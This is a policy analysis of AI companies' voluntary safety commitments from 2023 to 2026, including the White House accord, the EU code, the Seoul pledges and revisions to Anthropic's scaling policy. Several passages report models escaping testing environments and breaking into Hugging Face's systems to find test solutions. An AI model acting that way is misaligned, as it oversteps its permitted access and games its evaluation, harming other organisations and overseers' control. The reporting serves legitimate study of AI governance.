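Scharre and Lamberth use the historical record to judge the prospects for limits on military AI. They think a ban on all military uses is probably infeasible because AI has countless civilian applications, but that states might agree to limit particular uses. They recommend talks and other small steps now, which might make later agreements easier. Their evidence supports choosing clear, limited rules more than it supports starting early, because the main differences they find between successful and failed agreements are the weapon's value,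 the clarity of the rule, the number of states needed, and whether states can comply and check on each other.

A better test of timing would start with a list of technologies for which people foresaw a race, whether or not anyone signed an agreement. Researchers would record how much each party expected at the time to gain from racing, before looking at what happened. They could then compare early and late agreements with similar stakes. The 1899 votes at The Hague come closest to the reverse comparison, since the timing was the same but the stakes differed, and the stakes seem to have mattered a great deal.

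## What have AI developers signed when they expected regulation?

AI developers have signed three prominent safety agreements while expecting new rules. They signed the first in July 2023, when the White House was preparing an executive order on AI, and the second in July 2025, when a European statute was about to take effect on a fixed date. They signed the third in September 2026, when several American states had AI laws, Congress was considering a national one, and it was unclear which rules would survive.

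### Promises to last until a law arrived

The first agreement came in July 2023, when seven companies made eight commitments to the White House. They promised to test their models for dangers before release, share information about risks, and protect their models' weights, the learned numbers a thief could use to run a copy. They also promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, label AI-generated sound and images, publish what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and use AI to address problems such as climate change and cancer. Eight more companies joined in September 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024.

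The companies said they would keep these commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force. Such rules already seemed close, as the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, noted in its newsletter at the time that the White House was developing an executive order alongside the commitments. President Biden issued the order in October 2023, requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and Congress has not passed a law to replace it. The commitments were meant to be temporary but have outlasted the order. However, the companies did not specify whose regulations would end the commitments. Since the EU and California now regulate some of the same issues, a signatory could argue that part of its promise has expired.

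The July commitments also required nothing of a company until it built a model more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the others then on the market. The September text covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. The White House probably changed the wording because few of the new signatories were likely to overtake GPT-4, so the original terms would have required almost nothing of them.

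Some of the companies had publicly asked for regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. A month later, Time reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken parts of its AI Act. OpenAI could have wanted regulation but objected to parts of this law, so its testimony and lobbying don't establish why it signed.

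### Why early signers scored higher

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched what each company had published up to 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

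Companies scored 53 per cent on average, with Apple lowest at 13 per cent and OpenAI highest at 83 per cent. They did worst on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues give an average of 17 per cent for this in their summary, where they count Palantir as zero, and 23 per cent in their results, where they count it as fully compliant. Both figures are below the other seven averages.

Companies tended to score well on promises that were easy to keep. All 16 published what their models could do, which also advertises their products. All 16 got credit for joining a forum on safety standards, because they all belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to share non-public information with the government. Fourteen companies earned full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but eight of the 16 made no models that produce either.

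The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company that guarded its weights well but disclosed nothing about it would score zero for security. Wang and colleagues accept that some secrecy about security is reasonable, but point out that at least one company disclosed something on each of the three security indicators.

Companies that signed earlier scored higher:

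| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | Apple | 13.3% |

This is not evidence that signing early made companies behave better. The first two groups signed only two months apart, and both had more than 15 months to publish something before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's business better. The White House started with the leading developers, and the July text named several of their models, so the commitments were probably written with those companies' existing work in mind, which would make them easier to keep.

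The scores correspond more closely to membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, than to signing date. The Forum's six members, all of which signed in July, had the six highest scores, with an average of 74.4 per cent. The seventh July signatory, Inflection, scored 36.7 per cent, below the September average. Inflection's score is weak evidence by itself, because Microsoft had hired most of its staff in March 2024 and the company was no longer trying to compete at the frontier. Apple's low score is also weak evidence about late signing, because Apple had only five months to publish anything.

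The study also has no baseline from before the companies signed. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts test GPT-4 for dangers before releasing it in March 2023, four months before the company promised such testing. To measure the effect of signing, researchers would need to compare each company's practices before and after it signed, and compare them with those of similar companies that never signed.

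### A European code with a date attached

The EU's AI Act sets duties, which applied from 2 August 2025, for developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. From 2 August 2026, the Act allowed the European Commission to fine developers for breaches, by up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. At Meta's 2024 revenue of about 165 billion dollars, the maximum fine would be nearly 5 billion dollars.

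The Act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies, academics and campaign groups. They finished it on 10 July 2025, more than two months late and about three weeks before the duties began. Two chapters, on transparency and copyright, are for all developers of such models. The third, on safety and security, is for the few whose models are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

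The European code is voluntary, but a developer must obey the Act whether or not it signs. A developer that follows the code can use it to show compliance with the Act, and any other developer must show compliance another way. Signing the code was therefore a way to prepare for a law that was certain to apply, whereas the American commitments of 2023 were a temporary substitute for a law.

A week before the code appeared, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause the Act for two years. The Commission refused, and Mistral soon announced that it would sign the code. On 1 August, the day before the duties began, the Commission published a list of 26 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

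Meta refused to sign the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that it created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright rules an overreach. No major Chinese developer signed. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe. Its signature therefore suggests that it preferred the code to proving compliance another way, but is little evidence of whether it liked the rules.

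The two legal dates made it less risky to sign early. The Commission's AI Office said that during the first year, before fines became possible, it would treat signatories that had not yet done everything they promised as acting in good faith. Companies that did not sign the code could expect more requests for information.

Meta may have seen an advantage in waiting. It could spend that year learning how the Commission read the Act before it risked a fine, and it could still sign later. This is an inference from the dates, not the reason Kaplan gave. The dates can't explain why Meta refused while Google signed, since both companies faced the same ones. Meta's habit of releasing model weights for anyone to download might explain part of the difference, because it is harder for a developer to monitor or correct a model that others already hold.

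The Act also gave developers a reason to release models before 2 August 2025, because models on the market by then had until August 2027 to comply. If developers highly valued the two extra years, they should have rushed out new models in July. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, five days after the cutoff, so the extra time evidently did not determine when it released that model, at least.

### The White House accord of 2026

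On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord, a two-page document titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". At the time, they faced no national statute with a fixed date.

They agreed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor what its models can do and how they behave during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator will assess it, and an independent committee of the board will receive their reports and see that problems are fixed. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the companies also wrote that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

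The accord set no dates, so a company could have taken years to hire an auditor without violating it. The table lists the milestones that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed to on 3 December, as CNA reported them from a White House statement.

| Layer | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Announce a process for putting controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Monitoring | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
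| Internal team | Form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire the auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim" to hold a meeting to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

None of these dates had arrived by 4 December, and by then no signatory appears to have announced meeting a milestone early. The promises also differ in strength, because the companies "committed" to the minimum standards but only "aim" to have the board committee meet.

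The milestones are easier to meet than they might seem from the accord's wording. A company only has to sign a contract to hire an auditor, and the published terms do not specify what the auditor must see or when it must report. A company could also count something it already has, such as the safety committee that OpenAI's board set up in 2024. Anyone who later scores the companies on the accord will have the same problem as Wang and colleagues, who could not tell new conduct from old.

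The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, lead the task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for its work, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). That period ends in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the last milestone. The task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. If the companies meet their dates, they will be able to show working controls just as the task force decides what to recommend.

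### The laws the companies were watching

Some laws that developers could expect in 2026 would have added duties, and others would have removed them. Under federal pre-emption, a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. A developer that expected pre-emption had reason to do little to prepare for state rules and to care a great deal about what the national law would contain.

California's law on frontier AI has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's similar law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the day after the accord's first deadline.

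A Utah AI bill would have required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. In February, the White House told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, plans to reintroduce it. In Colorado, xAI and the US Justice Department sued over the state's AI Act, and the governor signed a milder replacement in May before any court had ruled. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, had asked him to veto it.

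OpenAI has openly proposed using voluntary agreements to satisfy state law. In August 2025, while California was still debating its bill, the company wrote to the governor asking the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The letter is clearer evidence of a motive than any signing date because it shows that OpenAI saw a legal use for its signature, though it does not prove that OpenAI signed the code for that reason.

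Congress has been less willing than the White House to override the states. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) recounts. President Trump then ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

In a June 2026 House draft, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In return, frontier developers would have faced audits twice a year (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers objected to the override. One of them, Fiefia, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists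 Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it would stop states from adding to those developers' duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. This was the main federal bill on frontier AI when the companies signed the accord. They could reasonably have expected a national law that required audits and, in exchange, freed them from different audit rules in each state.

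The midterm elections on 3 November changed that outlook. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one and would add audit and disclosure duties for AI systems that help build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. But the Democrats lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override a presidential veto, so a stricter law would still need Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

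In July the FTC asked for comments on a draft statement that federal rules could override state laws such as Colorado's. It had not adopted the statement by late November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues the agency has no power to override state law. The FTC has also opened an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Reuters reported it the day after the companies signed the accord, and Axios reported that it had been under way for weeks. It had no known outcome by early December.

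It is unclear whether the signatories knew about the inquiry or whether it influenced them, but the inquiry could still affect how seriously they take the accord. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often brought cases over broken privacy promises. A developer that falsely announced it had an independent auditor might face a deception case, even though the accord itself has no legal force. The FTC's chairman would then be enforcing promises he helped arrange as a leader of the task force.

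### A first step towards law, or terms written in advance?

Supporters of a national law can see the accord as a first draft. The companies raised the possibility of turning it into law, and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering doing so. Outside audits appear in the accord, in the FRONTIER Act, and in a blueprint for a federal framework on OpenAI's website. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the blueprint's audits and risk evaluations depend on earlier steps that the blueprint leaves out. A few rounds of voluntary audits could reveal what those steps are before Congress makes audits compulsory.

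Others expect the accord to replace a law. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it to mean that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Gan's model of competing labs, described earlier, also implies that the accord would not slow development, because its terms don't limit speed.

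Suspicion of the large companies rests on their access to the White House and on what the accord leaves out. According to Nolan, at least five of the six signatories had attended the August White House meeting that smaller labs complained about. The accord includes audits, which go to the company and its board, but unlike the California law, it doesn't require companies to publish anything or report incidents. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force has since told developers to report incidents. If Congress copied the four layers into law for every developer, small labs would also have to pay for an auditor and find independent directors, which large companies can do easily. The FRONTIER Act's computing threshold would spare most small labs this burden.

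These readings are compatible. The largest companies could write terms that suit them, and Congress could later adopt those terms because no others had been tested. The public would then get enforceable audits sooner but might wait much longer for disclosure.

The signatories' stated motives are about trust. The accord refers to building trust with customers and the public, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote that it "should give people more confidence" in the technology, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The article itself, rather than a signatory, describes the accord as an attempt to avoid heavy regulation. Infosecurity Magazine links the promise about hacking to recent incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in which models under test had reached outside systems. A company that has had such an incident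 has reason to promise better controls even if no law is coming.

Political spending offers further, mixed evidence. In 2025, technology executives and investors put more than 100 million dollars into a political fund, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #62*. The fund supports candidates who want light national rules in place of state ones. Greg Brockman, who signed the accord for OpenAI, was one of the fund's backers. Anthropic, by contrast, gave 20 million dollars in 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The six signatories evidently did not share one view of the law they expected, so a single motive is unlikely to explain all six signatures.

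Anything beyond this is inference from timing. The companies signed five weeks before elections that could, and did, produce a Congress more inclined to regulate. The models of regulatory threat described earlier predict that an industry in this position offers just enough to keep campaigners from pursuing a law. If that was the aim, the offer was too small, since Trahan made her bill stricter seven weeks later. The dated milestones of 3 December would then look like a better offer in response to a greater threat. But the White House convened the September meeting, and several developers had publicly called for a slower pace that month. The task force also has to finish its work by February whoever controls Congress, so it might have set the same deadlines if the Republicans had won.

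## What happened to AI safety commitments when competition intensified?

On 21 May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each company agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it measures severe risks, what level of risk it would find intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If safeguards couldn't keep a model's risks below that level, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The frameworks were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

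The promise not to develop or deploy had no exception for rivals' actions. But its strength depended on the companies, because each set its own thresholds and judged its own models against them.

### The Seoul deadline

More companies joined before the Paris summit, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The non-profit evaluator METR tracks which companies have published which policies in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, and its lists include four later signatories. The table combines those lists with the companies' publication dates.

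| Result | Original 16 | Later signatories |
|---|---|---|
| Framework by the summit | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI | Magic |
| Draft by the summit, final version later | xAI | |
| Framework after the summit | | Nvidia |
| Related document only | IBM, Samsung | |
| Nothing by December 2025 | Inflection, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu | 01.AI, MiniMax |

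Nine of the original 16 therefore met the deadline in full. Three of the nine, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had published frameworks before they signed, so the Seoul promise can explain at most the other six frameworks and xAI's draft. Most of those six companies published in the last eight days before the deadline, much as bargainers in the experiments described earlier settled just before time ran out. xAI promised to revise its draft within three months but took six.

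IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung wrote a framework for AI on its own devices. In December 2025, ten months after the deadline, METR recorded that six signatories had still published nothing, though any of them may have done so since. Mistral has meanwhile signed the European code of practice, which requires developers of the most powerful models to write a safety framework but does not require them to publish all of it.

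A competitive shock arrived three weeks before the deadline. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had not signed in Seoul, released a model that came close to the best American ones at what seemed a much lower cost. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon still published their frameworks. But publishing a framework is relatively easy, so this shows only that a new rival did not stop companies from keeping the easier part of their promise. Holding a model back is harder, and several companies qualified that commitment in the frameworks themselves.

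### Terms that refer to rivals

OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower. OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025 and added a term about competitors, announcing that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

The term lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards only if it first confirms that the danger has really changed and judges that loosening them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI reasons that once a dangerous system is available elsewhere, strict limits on its own system protect people less.

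The obvious objection is that the least careful developer then sets the minimum standard for everyone. Suppose, with invented scores, that OpenAI's safeguards rate 10 and a careless rival's rate 3. OpenAI could go down to 4 if it judged that the overall risk would hardly rise. It would make that judgement itself, while losing customers to the rival. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained that the same revision quietly dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of models. OpenAI has apparently never used the provision about rivals. The provision may change, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, according to Axios.

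Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 contains a looser exception. Google wrote that its adoption of the framework "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols", reasoning that some safeguards do society little good unless every leading developer has them. This reasoning is fair for protecting model weights, for example, because a thief who wants a dangerous model will steal the worst-guarded one. But Google did not say how many other developers have to act, and it did not promise to announce a change, so outsiders could find it hard to tell when the exception applied.

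Meta's framework from the same month has no such clause, but a rival's release might still loosen it without Meta revising anything. Meta reserved its most serious risk category for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model that adds little to what other companies already offer could fall outside that category. Meta also promised certain protections against theft only as far as they were "commercially practicable". Critics asked whether a company can fulfil the Seoul commitments with a document that contains such exceptions.

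### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic had made the strongest promise of the leading developers. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) called itself "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risks acceptable. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points out that the promise had always had an escape clause. In the first version, from 2023, a footnote let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. In the second version, from 2024, a footnote let the company lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent measures.

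Anthropic also revised the policy just before part of it took effect. On 14 May 2025, it dropped the requirement that security for its next tier of models withstand theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that security standard. Anthropic said the dangers in question did not call for protection against such insiders. That may be right, but because of the timing, the company never had to meet the stricter version.

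The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dated 24 February 2026, separated what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It dropped the pause pledge and moved the strictest safeguards to the industry list. "We cannot commit to following them unilaterally," the company wrote. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added public safety goals, which it does not regard as hard commitments, and regular reports on the overall risk from its models.

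Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on what Anthropic believes about its competitors. The table summarises them from the company's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July.

| What Anthropic believes | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and no rival is close | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
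| Every rival with such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed the rivals' safety, and delay if necessary |
| One rival has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A close rival has weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The first two rows apply only to models that could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. In July the company clarified that the second test measures the actual pace of progress, so a model would not count if other causes slowed progress enough to cancel out the speedup from AI tools. This makes the condition for the strongest promises harder to meet than it might seem.

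Williams and Freund emphasise that the default has changed. Under the second version, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if a rival was careless. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and tightens them if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead. The difference is large when evidence about rivals is poor. Suppose Anthropic has four close rivals, all of them careful, and a 70 per cent chance of obtaining strong evidence about each. Under the old policy, it would have to keep its strict safeguards, because nobody would have shown that any rival was careless. Under the new one, it has to match its rivals' safety only if the evidence is strong for all four, which happens about 24 per cent of the time.

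In the game from the first section, each developer restrains itself until the other races. If every developer instead waited for proof that the others were restraining themselves, none would begin. Anthropic's risk reports could help by giving rivals some of the evidence they would need. The company says it hopes that legible demonstrations of safety will prevent a race to the bottom.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

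Anthropic mainly argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others continued, it says, the companies with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do useful safety research. One executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A less familiar reason was that, under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare it.

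No pause had yet caused Anthropic to fall behind more reckless rivals. The company wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it weakened its promise in anticipation of a shock. This is perhaps the clearest statement in this reference by a company that an expected change in competition led it to rewrite a commitment.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that many outsiders concluded Anthropic had broken its word, and that some decided no safety commitment from an AI company was worth anything. In a forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter argued that Anthropic had clearly presented the old policy as unconditional, and that if it had meant to restrain itself only if others did, it could have written that.

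The footnotes show that the old promise was formally conditional. But Williams and Freund, who work on AI governance at the research institute GovAI, write that Anthropic let people believe otherwise. They already thought the company was unlikely to pause, and they prefer honesty about its constraints to a promise it would not keep. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that companies that copied its original framework will copy the retreat without the new disclosures. They also think a company that considers the problem collective should campaign harder for regulation.

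Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with its Seoul commitments. In Seoul, the company promised not to deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below its threshold, but it now reserves the right to proceed when a careless rival is close. The new policy is still difficult to call a breach, because Anthropic sets its own thresholds and has not admitted to releasing a model above them.

### A letter, an essay and a matching pledge

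Some of the same people began asking for a coordinated slowdown after concluding that they could not slow down alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier". They believed that their companies were close to automating AI research and that capabilities might then advance too fast for anyone to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for controlling the pace, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

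The signatories asked for the means to arrange a pause, not for a pause itself. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and research leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, but they signed as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything. They also disagreed about what they wanted. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, hoped that the companies would design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

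On 12 September Amodei published an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate their pace, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for anyone else. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed about pacing and pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also said they agreed.

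OpenAI matched the proposal that slows a company the least. Evaluators working inside the company may find problems that delay a model, but until they do, the company can develop as fast as before. The executives agreed in principle to the second proposal, coordinating the pace, but gave no numbers or dates. The pledges could still make restraint easier later if, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest, embedded evaluators let rivals see each other's hidden progress earlier.

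### May rivals agree to slow down?

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI. They accused the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to the July statement and want to represent subscribers nationwide.

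The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They accept that each company may choose on its own to slow down. They also don't object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

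In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument from an engineers' association that had forbidden its members to compete on price when bidding for work. The association argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that competitors cannot defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A simple pact to slow AI development would face the same objection.

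Joint restraint can also be bad for safety. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution-control devices, and the companies settled without admitting it. A court therefore cannot assume that an agreement benefits the public just because it slows companies down.

The plaintiffs have a difficult case in other respects. They must prove an agreement, and companies that independently reach the same decision have not made one. Three executives publicly praised a rival's essay, but that does not clearly amount to an agreement. The clearest promise among them, to admit evaluators, doesn't restrict how much any company develops or sells, and American law is usually more tolerant of common safety standards than of limits on output. The suit had no known outcome by early December.

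The threat of a lawsuit can discourage cooperation that a court would have allowed. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes concern inside the companies that working with competitors will attract antitrust regulators, and notes that Anthropic had asked regulators what is permissible. In April 2026 the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said that his team discussed AI companies' collaboration "every single day," according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant*. But that same month, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from copying their models. The companies seem more willing to accept legal risk when cooperation also protects their business.

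Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The Justice Department can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to sue over a particular plan, but customers can still sue. The Defense Production Act offers stronger protection because it gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement sponsored by the government. Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption before it began, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. He is probably right about evaluators, but it is less clear that he is right about pace.

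The law therefore permits the kind of restraint that the companies consider futile. The legal website Lawfare quotes Anthropic's view that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. The remaining option is government action, but President Trump dismissed the idea that AI might destroy humanity as a "HOAX".

### Pledges and conduct

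A company that makes a pledge tells outsiders what it intends to do. A matching pledge from a rival gives some reassurance that the first company will not carry the burden alone, but it does not verify either company's conduct. Verification requires someone outside the company to confirm that it did what it promised. The events since July 2026 are at different stages.

| Step | Status | What an outsider could confirm |
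|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" statement | Request by individuals | Who signed |
| Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators | Pledge | Whether evaluators start work, and what they may see and publish |
| OpenAI's promise to do the same | Matched pledge | The same |
| A coordinated pace | Agreement in principle | Nothing yet, since nobody has named a pace |
| OpenAI's pauses in training | Conduct that the company reported | Little, without access to its computers |

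The last row covers the only step that required a sacrifice, which OpenAI took alone. In August, it suspended some of the training of its latest models. Fortune reported that it paused training again in late September, after its agents had again escaped from a secure testing environment. OpenAI told the public about both pauses, but rivals can't check that it stopped or know exactly what it stopped, because outsiders can't distinguish a paused training run from a secret one.

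In early December it was still unclear how far either company had got with embedded evaluators. The White House accord of late September, which both signed, commits them to hiring an outside auditor by the end of the year, and a company might use one contract to satisfy both promises. The contract's terms would then matter a great deal, and such terms can vary widely even within Anthropic's own policy. The policy provides for a yearly outside review of whether the company followed its procedures, but that review does not cover whether its models are safe. The outside reviewers of its risk reports, by contrast, may publish their disagreements with the company.

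### Automation or the summer's accidents?

The signatories of the July statement gave one reason for acting, the approach of automated AI research. But shortly before the statement, OpenAI's models had also broken out of their testing environment during an internal test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for solutions to the test. Anthropic and Meta have had incidents too. Either the expected shock from automated research or these incidents could explain why companies became more willing to act jointly.

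The order of events partly supports the first explanation. Anthropic called the problem a collective one in February, five months before the Hugging Face attack, and around that time the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind were already suggesting that no company could slow down alone without regulators. Expected automation can also explain why single-company promises weakened while interest in joint ones grew. If AI systems are about to speed up research, a company that pauses alone will fall behind faster, but a pause by all companies will prevent more danger.

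A comparison between companies also gives weak evidence that accidents were not the main cause of support for pacing. If they were, the companies that had accidents should have been the ones to support it. Anthropic and OpenAI fit that pattern, but the other three companies do not. Meta had an incident, yet its chief executive played down the danger. The leaders of Google DeepMind and xAI backed Amodei, although Infosecurity Magazine linked neither company to such incidents. Five companies are too few to settle the matter, and each leader had expressed views about AI risk for years.

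The accidents explain the companies' actions better than they explain their requests. OpenAI paused training after its agents escaped, and placing evaluators inside a company is a natural response to models that misbehave during internal tests. Forecasts of automation had circulated for years without leading to either step. Amodei did not separate the two causes. He warned in September that large groups of AI agents acting outside human control might seize the internet within six months, and told CBS News that he had not fully appreciated what such fast progress would be like.

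Rivalry with China may also have contributed. Chinese state media dismissed the call for restraint as a reaction to Chinese competition, and Amodei had written openly that he wanted to slow China's progress and widen the American lead. Slowing American companies would not achieve that by itself, so the accusation fits his international proposals better than his promise to admit evaluators.

The causes are hard to separate because the accidents were also evidence of capability. A model that can break into another company's servers is closer to being able to do AI research unaided, so each incident probably made automation seem nearer. If the companies lost interest in joint pacing after a year without a serious incident, even as AI systems took over more of the research, fear of accidents would probably have been the stronger motive.

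## How can an early commitment be written to survive a shock?

Anthropic weakened its pause pledge because it expected to face careless rivals one day. Companies that foresee such a change can instead plan for it in an agreement that sets when the duties start, when they lapse and the penalty for leaving. Five design choices recur in research on treaties and in proposals for AI. Each protects against a particular kind of shock and has its own weakness.

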